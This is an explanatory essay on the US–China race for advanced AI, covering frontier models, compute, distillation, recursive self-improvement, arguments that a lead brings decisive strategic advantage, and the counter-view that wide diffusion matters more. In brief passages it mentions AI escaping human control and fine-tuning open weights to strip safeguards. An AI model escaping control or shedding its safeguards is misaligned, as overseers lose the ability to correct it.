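# Control of advanced AI as a strategic advantage: the race to lead and its effects on security and safety

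## What is being raced for, and by whom

The AI race is the competition among companies and among states to build the most capable artificial intelligence and to benefit from it. Nearly all the developers at or near the front are American or Chinese. On its page for *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the White House says the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It expects whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits.

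Not everyone accepts the word "race". In the Brookings Institution podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan said the idea "flattens everything". R. David Edelman, a cyber diplomat in the Obama administration, agreed, but added that some people on both sides do see a race and act accordingly. Accounts of what they are racing for also differ.

### What a leader holds

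A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry. Developers build these models by deep learning, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, explains roughly as follows. A model is a network of simple processing units in layers, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength. In training, the network works through a very large number of examples, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the strengths to reduce the network's mistakes. The final strengths are the model's weights, and they contain what the model has learned.

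A model's weights are a file. Whoever has the file and enough chips can run the model without asking its maker, and can train it further, including to remove its safeguards. Most leading American companies keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, while many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. On the Brookings podcast, Edelman compared using a closed model to going to a restaurant and using an open one to getting the recipe. The comparison slightly overstates what downloaders get, which is a working model, usually without the training data and methods used to make it.

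Developers need compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres, both to train models and to run them for customers. Compute is expensive and very unevenly spread. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars, counting data and skilled labour along with compute. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a December 2026 podcast essay from a careers non-profit, puts US AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's.

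Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how used to build a model, such as how to arrange the network, what to train it on and in what order, and how to get more out of each chip. They matter separately from the weights because they help developers build the next model, whereas the weights provide the current one. DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known outside the field, showed the value of these insights in January 2025 when it released a model that rivalled the best American ones. DeepSeek said training it had cost $6 million, at a time when American companies were spending tens of millions.

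Insights are largely in people's heads, so talent is the remaining asset. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay by Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives figures on AI talent. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries.

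People often cite data and electricity as well, usually as Chinese advantages. Qian doubts that either matters much at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace missing chips. Developers everywhere draw on much the same public internet, and about 1.1% of its pages are in Chinese. Training also relies less on raw text than it did. Pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns general patterns from huge quantities of text, took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 7% for late 2026, with 55% going to post-training, which later refines the model's skills and needs specialised data that raw text cannot easily supply.

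A competitor can also gain some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights or its makers' know-how. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them.

### AGI, superintelligence and automated AI research

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the goal that American companies name most often, though it has never had a settled definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Bengio and colleagues define it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. METR's *AGI*, a short guide by a non-profit that tests AI systems, traces the term to a 1997 paper on international security, whose author had in mind AI usable in "any phase of industrial or military operations" that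 would otherwise need a human mind. METR itself defines AGI as AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects lasting months. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly adopted a threshold of $100 billion in profits, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has suggested economic growth of 10% a year.

Definitions of AGI all describe AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, but they differ enough that two honest observers could disagree about whether somebody has already built it. Edelman expects no "big memo" on the day AGI arrives, and thinks one can argue that a form of it exists now. Because it is hard to tell when AGI has been reached, many strategists care more about what lies beyond it.

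The standard definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Current American documents also use the term much more loosely, for AI in general, including ordinary chatbots. According to *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, a November 2026 report by the Indian news agency IANS, President Trump signed an order on September 29 telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official correspondence.

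If AGI leads to superintelligence, it will do so through automated AI research, which means using AI systems to find and make improvements to AI. A system that can propose an experiment, write the code, run it and interpret the result helps build a successor that does all of this better. People in the industry call this loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists it with AGI among the things that companies are racing for.

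This kind of compounding matters here because it could make a lead grow. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, mentions it as one way a small initial lead could become much larger. As a toy example, suppose one developer is six months ahead and its newest system doubles the speed of its research. Six months later, the rival reaches the point where the leader was at the start, but the leader has made a year's worth of progress at the old pace. If the rival's research then doubles in speed too, it needs six months to cover that distance. The lead in time is still six months, but the gap in ability has doubled. If the rival never gets the speed-up, the lead grows in both time and ability.

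### Four things people call leading

The most ambitious meaning of "leading" is decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom introduced the term in its present sense in 2014, for a level of technological and other advantages that would enable an AI project to achieve "complete world domination". Whoever had it could then form a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The advantage is relative to rivals, so a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out. It adds that dominating everyone may be much harder than threatening to destroy them. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the term more strictly, as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by one's opponents.

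Some writers have adapted the idea to states. Patell and Guest use a version in which a state can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. In practice, the state must also be able to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to an acceptable level.

History has no clear example of a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by KatjaGrace (2014), one participant proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. Others replied that epidemics and local allies were responsible for much of the Spanish success. The same participant proposed the United States in 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing a very large part of its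 territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so the destruction of a few cities might not have defeated it. KatjaGrace remarked that even if the United States could have used the bomb to dominate the world, no small group inside the project could easily have done so. Whether a company or its government would hold such an advantage is also an open question for AI.

News reports of "winning" often refer to something far more modest, such as having the best model that month. In late November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stood first among public models on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Such leads are brief. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Fable 5.2 to November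 9, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to November 10 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to November 17. No model leads on every test, either. Anthropic's own results put Gemini 4 Carbon ahead on a test of automation tasks, 53.9% to 51.4%. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 12 major releases by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to November 18, and 44 in the year.

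Leading can also mean having the most users, and companies rank differently by that measure. ByteDance's chatbot, which is popular in China, has 380 million monthly users, and OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than twice that many each week. But among businesses that pay for direct access to models, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, puts Anthropic's share of spending at 55%, nearly double OpenAI's. Governments also care about market share. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said, "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." The "stack" includes chips, data centres and technical standards as well as models.

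States are also competing to have the armed forces and intelligence services best equipped with AI. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, treat this as separate from the contest to build the best model, and they think the United States could win that contest and still do badly in this one. They say American security agencies buy slowly and do not get the newest models early, while the Chinese state obliges civilian industry to share technology with the military. Even a large military edge, such as much better drones and intelligence, would fall short of decisive strategic advantage, because the stronger state could not dictate to a rival that could still retaliate with unacceptable damage.

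### The contenders in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead the race. Behind them are Meta, Amazon, xAI, which makes Grok, and Nvidia, which also designs most of the chips the others depend on. Pejic thinks the leading group is narrowing to Anthropic and Google for financial reasons. Anthropic raised $107 billion through its stock market debut and an accompanying private placement, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, against OpenAI's $10 billion. Google can fund its models from its other businesses and makes its own chips. Pejic's is an investor's view, and it assumes that model quality rises roughly in proportion to spending. OpenAI still has the largest consumer audience and a flagship model less than three weeks old.

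The Chinese field is wider. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, names more than a dozen companies with their own model families. They include the technology giants Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and the food-delivery company Meituan entered in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. These companies commonly publish their models' weights, but Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, from November, is closed. By most public measures, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by six to nine months.

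Companies compete with domestic rivals at least as hard as with foreign ones. Chan describes a contest among American laboratories to reach AGI first, which he thinks is driving data-centre spending that some estimates put at a trillion dollars or more for 2027. Gul finds that Chinese companies compete with one another as fiercely as with foreign companies. In its charter, OpenAI worried about late-stage development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did. OpenAI also committed in the charter to being at the cutting edge, because it believed that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

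The US and Chinese governments build almost no frontier models themselves, but they buy, regulate, subsidise and restrict AI. The Pentagon has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. In mid-November, Amar Ujala's *ट्रंप का नया दांव* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the US administration was about to name more than two dozen companies "national champions", with faster export licences and official backing abroad. In Chan's view, Beijing's priority is to use AI throughout the economy. IANS reported that the two governments agreed during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September to set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for AI-related incidents.

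A government and its companies do not always want the same thing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for selling more chips to China in the face of American export controls. When Washington approved sales of one of Nvidia's top chips in January 2026, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect the domestic chip industry. Outsiders may not distinguish a company's aims from its government's, though. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power, although a private firm had built it. If that habit persists, a company that only means to beat a domestic rival can alarm a foreign government.

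### Where the views part

Writers disagree about whether the first to build advanced AI would gain something that no one else could. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one doctrine in which sufficiently advanced AI would produce new weapons and other technologies that give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this is less likely than advocates of racing suppose, partly because progress may come in steps too small for any single one to be decisive. Other writers think the important gains go to whoever uses AI most widely, in which case reaching the frontier first may matter little.

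The other disagreement is over the dangers of the race. Kahl and Mitre's list of contests includes a "race to the bottom", in which competitors cut corners on safety to get ahead, and Patell and Guest worry that a state which expects to lose might start a war to prevent it. Some people who take these dangers seriously still want a lead, because it would give them room to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours pacing, meaning an agreed slowing of progress so that safety work can keep up, but he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of authoritarian states. Qian heard the same reasoning from several people in Washington, but when asked how far ahead would be far enough, none of them had a clear answer.

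## The view that the first to lead could dominate the rest

For the people who take the strongest view of AI leadership, a lead of a year or two would be far enough ahead to dominate everyone else, and a few months might do. Their argument goes like this:

1. AI systems become good enough to do AI research.
2. Each improvement speeds up the next. The leader's gains compound, and a short lead in time becomes a wide gap in ability (see "How long a lead would last").
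3. The leader puts its AI to work on the rest of science and engineering, and pulls decades ahead in technology.
4. The new technology includes weapons and cyber operations that rivals cannot answer (see "Whether a lead in AI can be turned into military superiority").
5. The leader uses its superiority to stop anyone from catching up (see "Whether leadership in AI brings political power").

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether one project could dominate the rest depended on how quickly AI went from roughly human level to superintelligence. If this took days or weeks, the leading project would probably finish before any other had started the transition, and could then gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it took decades, several projects would probably make the transition at the same time. If it took months or years, either outcome was possible.

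Bostrom was writing about AI projects in general. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*, and his version is the one that spread. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), noted that he is also an AI investor, which gives him a stake in how seriously people take his forecasts.

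### Why a lead might grow

Researchers often measure algorithmic progress in "effective compute", the amount of computing that the old methods would have needed to get the same result. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner estimated that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year, increasing effective compute at least 100,000-fold. He compared the jump to a preschooler becoming a smart high-school student, but starting from systems already as good as expert AI researchers.

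If the follower later gets the same speed-up, it widens the gap in ability only once. The gap keeps widening only if progress keeps getting faster. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and each doubling of ability takes half as long as the one before: six months, then three, then six weeks. When the leader finishes its first doubling, it is twice as capable as the rival. Four and a half months later it has doubled twice more, while the rival has not finished its first doubling, so the leader is more than four times as capable. If every doubling takes six months, the leader stays twice as capable. If doublings get harder, taking six months, then 12, then 24, the gap falls to about 1.2 times within two years, although both sides keep improving.

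Aschenbrenner considered several factors that might make the slower cases more likely. Developers have limited compute for experiments, AI may still need people for parts of the work, and improvements may get harder to find. He thought none of these would definitely slow progress. The idea of a runaway lead depends on his being right about that.

*2028* (2026), a policy paper Anthropic published in May with two scenarios for the United States and China, bases its version of the compounding argument on chips. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and find more algorithmic improvements, which then get more out of the compute. Anthropic expects this loop to tighten as models do more of the research, until an advantage in compute becomes "a durable lead in AI itself". The paper cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026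 and 2% in 2027.

Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, if they stop Chinese laboratories from getting American chips through smuggling and overseas data centres, and from distilling American models. In its good scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, and China doesn't have models comparable to that year's American releases until 2029 or 2030. In its bad scenario, the US government leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

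Several things make that forecast less certain. Chinese models are now six to nine months behind, so Anthropic is predicting that the lead will grow by at least a third and may quadruple. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells some of the models that Chinese companies distil. The biggest difficulty is that an American advantage in computing power of roughly 16 to 1 has not yet produced the lasting lead that the argument predicts. Anthropic blames the loopholes, and there is some support for that. Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* (2026) reported a September statement by American security agencies that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others had taken billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models since late 2024. But if a follower can copy this much while the leader sells its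 models to the public, a lasting lead requires the leader's advantage to compound fast enough to outpace copying as well as ordinary competition.

There is much better evidence that AI is starting to automate AI research. In McGuire, Duffy and colleagues' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of short pieces from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the China specialist Chris McGuire described AI improvements as "self-reinforcing and accelerating". Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, could complete software tasks that take experts nearly five hours, with 50% reliability. Two years earlier, AI's limit at that reliability was a two-minute task. McGuire also quoted Amodei's statement that Claude was writing the "vast majority" of the code for new Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei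 wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation of AI.

Amodei is describing his own industry, and writing code is only part of research. McGuire put the American lead over China at seven months around the start of 2026, and it is about the same now, though one might expect China to be falling far behind if AI research has sped up this much. A steady lead in time is compatible with compounding, because the gap in ability can still widen, but it does not show that any country is getting much further ahead.

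### From better research to better weapons

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a lead in technology can decide a war is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, 292 coalition soldiers died, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which included guided weapons, better sensors and tank sights, better fighter jets and early stealth aircraft.

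To apply this to AI, he has to estimate how many years of ordinary technological progress each year of lead is worth. He assumes that superintelligence would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, because whoever had it could run billions of automated scientists and engineers day and night. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, similarly estimates a century of general technological progress in a decade. At about ten years of progress for each year of lead, a lead of two or three years would reproduce the Gulf War gap. Today's lead would be worth five to eight years of ordinary progress, which is useful but far less than the coalition's advantage over Iraq. Aschenbrenner still thinks a lead of months could be enough if the leader's systems went from roughly human level to far beyond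 it in that time.

Amodei uses a much steeper rate. His arguments start from powerful AI, which Amodei (2026) defines in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can work alone for days or weeks, and its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from 2026, he imagines 100 million of these geniuses, with 10 million each on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on. He writes that a nation three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. This image equates a three-year lead with about 500 years of technology, but he does not derive it from anything.

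The Gulf War comparison has a better basis, but it leaves out several differences. The coalition had already built its weapons in quantity and trained people to use them, whereas even a superb missile designed by an AI would still have to be built. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein also stayed in power for another 12 years, so even a lopsided victory did not give the winners control of the country.

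Aschenbrenner expects that once AI solves robotics, robot factories will build more robot factories, economies will grow by tens of percent a year, and the leader will produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. His argument therefore depends on a second technical revolution, in robotics, arriving while the lead lasts. He and Amodei also think advanced AI might be able to find and disable a rival's nuclear forces, though Amodei says he is unsure.

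Cyber operations need no factories, and in this area there is at least an example of a lead. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview that could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks by itself. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. It expects governments to be able to deploy new abilities of this kind "in weeks, not years". This is a good reason to want to be first, but much weaker evidence that the leader could dominate, because the same model lets defenders fix the vulnerabilities, and the advantage shrinks when rivals build something comparable.

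Amodei accepts that countermeasures exist but argues that they will work only for countries with AI about as good as the attacker's. Otherwise, the attacker will have better drones in greater numbers and will get past the defenders' computer security. He compares the position of a country with no powerful AI of its own to "a war between humans and mice". This comparison seems right for a country with no advanced AI, but it applies less well to one whose models are eight months old.

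### Stopping anyone from catching up

The last step in the argument is the least defended, though the claim that dominance would be permanent depends on it. In Aschenbrenner's version, the gap becomes too wide to close, and a country months behind on AGI might be "permanently left behind". He wants the democracies to stop short of conquest. He proposes that the United States use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else and offer help with peaceful uses of AI in return, as it did with nuclear technology. He calls this the only approach that has been shown to work.

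The nuclear precedent gives this view little support. The American monopoly on atomic bombs ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. Britain, France and China had all followed by 1964, four years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. American leadership helped keep many smaller countries from building the bomb, but it did not stop the rivals that worried Americans most.

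Permanent rule within one country is easier to picture, and the prospect explains why Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear a Chinese lead in particular. A dictator needs soldiers and police to carry out his orders, and they sometimes refuse. Aschenbrenner thinks robotic forces loyal to one leader, along with AI that checks every citizen for dissent, would remove the danger of coups and popular revolts. Amodei makes the same argument and adds that it would hold even if no country could conquer the others, because several great powers could each repress their own people indefinitely.

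An authoritarian state would not necessarily attack other countries. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country, and that Amodei should instead ask whether China is aggressive. It says he confuses the two, citing his concession that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China. Aschenbrenner does offer some evidence of aggression, such as Beijing's aim of taking Taiwan by force, but he admits that he does not know what the Chinese leadership intends.

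### Permanent dominance, or just staying ahead

People who talk about "winning" the AI race may mean that the leader could permanently dominate everyone else. Or they may be making the weaker claim that democracies need to stay ahead to deter attacks and have the main say over the rules, whether or not anyone could dominate the world.

Aschenbrenner claims outright that the first to lead could dominate the rest, while Bostrom claims this only if the climb to superintelligence is fast. Some American officials now talk in the same way. On September 8, 2026, according to Bloomberg, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there was "no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", and that if China pulled away in AI "nothing else would matter", including the large American defence budget. Bloomberg thought he was partly addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes, so his remarks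 may not reflect a considered strategic judgement.

President Trump told journalists in Ireland on September 13 that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). He was speaking the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and he suggested that winning would also help to deal with the risks. On September 22, he declared that the country would keep racing to become the undisputed leader (Datoc, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, 2026). A week later, IANS quoted him as saying there would be "a winner and a loser", and probably no second place (*Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*).

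Taken literally, that is the strong claim, but Trump has not explained what the winner would win. His administration's written policy is closer to the weaker one. Garekar (2026) recounts in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump signed an order that revoked a Biden directive on AI oversight and told agencies to plan for sustaining American dominance. This led to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which "dominance" mostly means faster innovation, lighter regulation and exports of American technology. Jessica Brandt, another fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the Plan also promises vigorous advocacy against Chinese influence in international standards bodies. She thinks "race" may be the wrong metaphor, because a race ends at a single moment and the winner takes everything, and she prefers to compare the competition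 to a decathlon.

McGuire also takes a weaker position. He writes about rapid, self-reinforcing progress and expects Americans to conclude that maximising their lead over China is a vital national interest, but he does not claim that the leader could rule the rest. He does suggest that Washington might attempt a global non-proliferation system for certain extremely advanced AI abilities, which he thinks is possible because the United States dominates AI infrastructure.

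Anthropic's paper is the fullest statement of the weaker claim. It says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has won conclusively. It describes an ongoing contest over how capable the models are, how widely each country uses them, whose technology the world buys, and which societies stay politically stable. Anthropic considers model capability the most important of these, but allows that China could make up for slightly worse models by adopting them faster. The lead it wants would deter aggression, give democracies time to write the rules, and increase their leverage over Beijing in talks on AI safety.

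Amodei makes both claims. He makes the strong one when he warns that a "global totalitarian dictatorship" might follow if China led. The weaker one appears in his proposal that a coalition of democracies share chips, deny them to adversaries, and draw in other countries until, ideally, the whole world has joined. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and also proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

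In practice the two claims are harder to distinguish than their holders suggest. Amodei writes that a coalition with predominance in powerful AI could contain autocracies as well as defend itself against them. An official in Beijing would have trouble telling that from a plan to dominate China.

### The missing steps

The most direct recent attack on the argument is *The Race to What?* (2026) by Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China goes on, and that it needs drones and defences against Chinese drones. But he finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated", and calls the argument an incomplete link chain, a term from competitive debating. Amodei had written that Chinese projects would run the risks of misaligned AI and, even if they avoided those risks,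 could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

Bauschard asks what China would be leading in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model while the other had robots in more of its factories, and the best model in September might be second best in October. To turn a better model into a better army, a country also needs minerals, energy, factories, engineers and trained units. Bauschard accepts that a specific gap could be a major strategic advantage, for example if Chinese systems could attack American weapons and infrastructure and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. But he objects that people who invoke a "lead" rarely identify any such gap.

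Aschenbrenner and Amodei explain more of the steps from an AI lead to dominance than Bauschard's criticism of one passage suggests. They describe drones, cyberattacks and automated factories, and Amodei explains why he thinks the lead could grow. But they offer little evidence that these things would arrive in large enough quantities before the second-placed country had them too.

Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control, then treating it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. This is a little unfair, since Amodei's passage covers both possibilities. But it points to a real problem for anyone who thinks superintelligence would guarantee its owner's supremacy, because the owner would have to be able to control it.

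The usual reply is that nobody needs to prove every step of the argument. After reviewing the reasons nuclear deterrence might survive, Amodei concludes that "it seems too high stakes to take a risk". This reply has some force. If the argument has only a 5% chance of being right, and China would otherwise have an even chance of taking the lead, the chance of defeat is 2.5%, which is very high for something nobody could undo. A policy that cut it to 0.5% would be worth an enormous amount of money.

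But besides costing money, the same policy could create other dangers. If it added more than two percentage points to the chance of an equally permanent disaster, such as losing control of the AI or fighting a nuclear war over it, the world would be worse off. The reply is therefore a good argument for protecting model weights from thieves, which helps preserve a lead and adds little danger, but a much weaker one for skipping safety tests to release a model sooner.

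China's leaders can reason the same way. If they see even a small chance that an American lead would become permanent, they have grounds to take large risks to prevent it. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

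## The view that advantage goes to whoever uses AI most widely

China would have reason to take such risks only if the first country to build the most capable AI gained something the second could never have. Many political scientists, computer scientists and former officials doubt that it would. They think AI is more like electricity than the atom bomb. Several countries developed electric power at about the same time in the late 19th century, and none of them could keep it from the others. The countries that rebuilt their factories and cities around it gained the most.

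People who hold this view think a country gains power through diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across its economy, government and armed forces. In their view, a few months' lead in inventing the technology matters little. For example, one country might get a new AI ability in January and take 36 months to put it to work throughout its industry. A rival that gets the same ability eight months later but needs only 24 months to spread it would finish four months earlier.

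*Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a 2026 paper from the American non-profit Asia Society, rejects the idea that the race has a finish line. It describes AGI as a fast-changing collection of technologies that competitors would copy, as they copied the atom bomb. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, prefers to talk about winning "the AI future" rather than the race. He wants the United States to build more power stations, revive its manufacturing and work out how to get companies and workers to use AI. Otherwise, he thinks China might do better once compute stops being the main bottleneck.

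Wide use of AI can outweigh inventing it only if rivals soon match each advance. In 2026, Asia Society put the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from more than a year despite tightening American export controls. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a 2026 opinion piece on the national security website The Cipher Brief, gave the same estimate. Both estimates look too low, since the gap is still six to nine months. Chinese developers match each American model within a year, as this view requires, but the gap has not kept shrinking.

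### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives this view its historical basis in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding thinks the technologies that matter most are general-purpose ones, which keep improving, have uses in many industries, and bring gains only after people change how they work. These gains, he argues, take decades to arrive and go to the country that spreads the technology most widely. To do that, a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each trade more than it needs a few brilliant inventors. Ding is arguing against the theory that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries.

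One of his cases is Japan's challenge to the United States. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book for the International Monetary Fund, that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would become the leading economic power because it dominated industries such as consumer electronics and semiconductors. By the late 1980s Japanese companies sold about half of the world's semiconductors. Dominating new industries was not enough for Japan to overtake the United States. Its economy grew by little more than 1% a year in the 1990s, while the American economy grew by more than 3%.

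Ding's explanation is that the computer was the general-purpose technology of the time, and that Americans used it across much more of their economy than the Japanese did. Purdue University had opened the first American computer science department in 1962, and many other universities followed, so banks, offices and factories could hire programmers. Japan had excellent hardware engineers but trained far fewer programmers.

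Japan is an imperfect example because its share and property prices crashed at the start of the 1990s and its banks spent years dealing with bad loans. That would have held back growth however many programmers it had. The case is still good evidence that a country can lead the world in a glamorous industry without becoming the dominant power.

Ding concluded that diffusion favoured the United States over China, although people who cite him often assume the opposite. He thought the United States was more likely to have computer scientists and AI specialists spread throughout its economy. He also admitted that forecasting technology is speculative. The argument depends on AI turning out to be a general-purpose technology like earlier ones, whose effects took decades to build up.

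### From a new ability to a changed economy

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why diffusion takes so long. They call AI "normal" but compare it to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, though over decades.

*AI as Normal Technology* describes four stages by which AI comes into wide use. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate them with programming. Researchers first develop a method, here language models. Companies then build products on it, such as a code editor with AI inside. Early adopters learn what the products are good for, and some people who could not program before start making simple apps. In the last stage everyone else adapts, and software made for just one person might become common. A different factor limits the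 speed of each stage.

A model that does well on tests can still be useless as a product. OpenAI has sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, so that its models can give pesticide advice for particular farms. Users also learn slowly. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reported in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day.

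Institutions change even more slowly. Air traffic control runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the harm from the delay in modernising it is obvious. In many workplaces, earlier software has already sped up the tasks that were easy to speed up, so AI often helps with tasks that were not causing delays. A lawyer who can draft a brief in a minute does not get an earlier court hearing, and the opposing lawyer can draft more briefs too.

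Narayanan and Kapoor's slogan is "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, which makes adoption seem very fast, but most of those people will go on working as they did before. Something similar happened when factories adopted electricity. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit.

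One of their own examples shows that some of these barriers are much weaker than others. Use of the reasoning models rose dramatically in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. Before then, few people had bothered to open the menu for choosing a model, and one product update removed most of that barrier. A product update cannot remove other barriers, such as the need to modernise air traffic control.

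### Two leaders in different things

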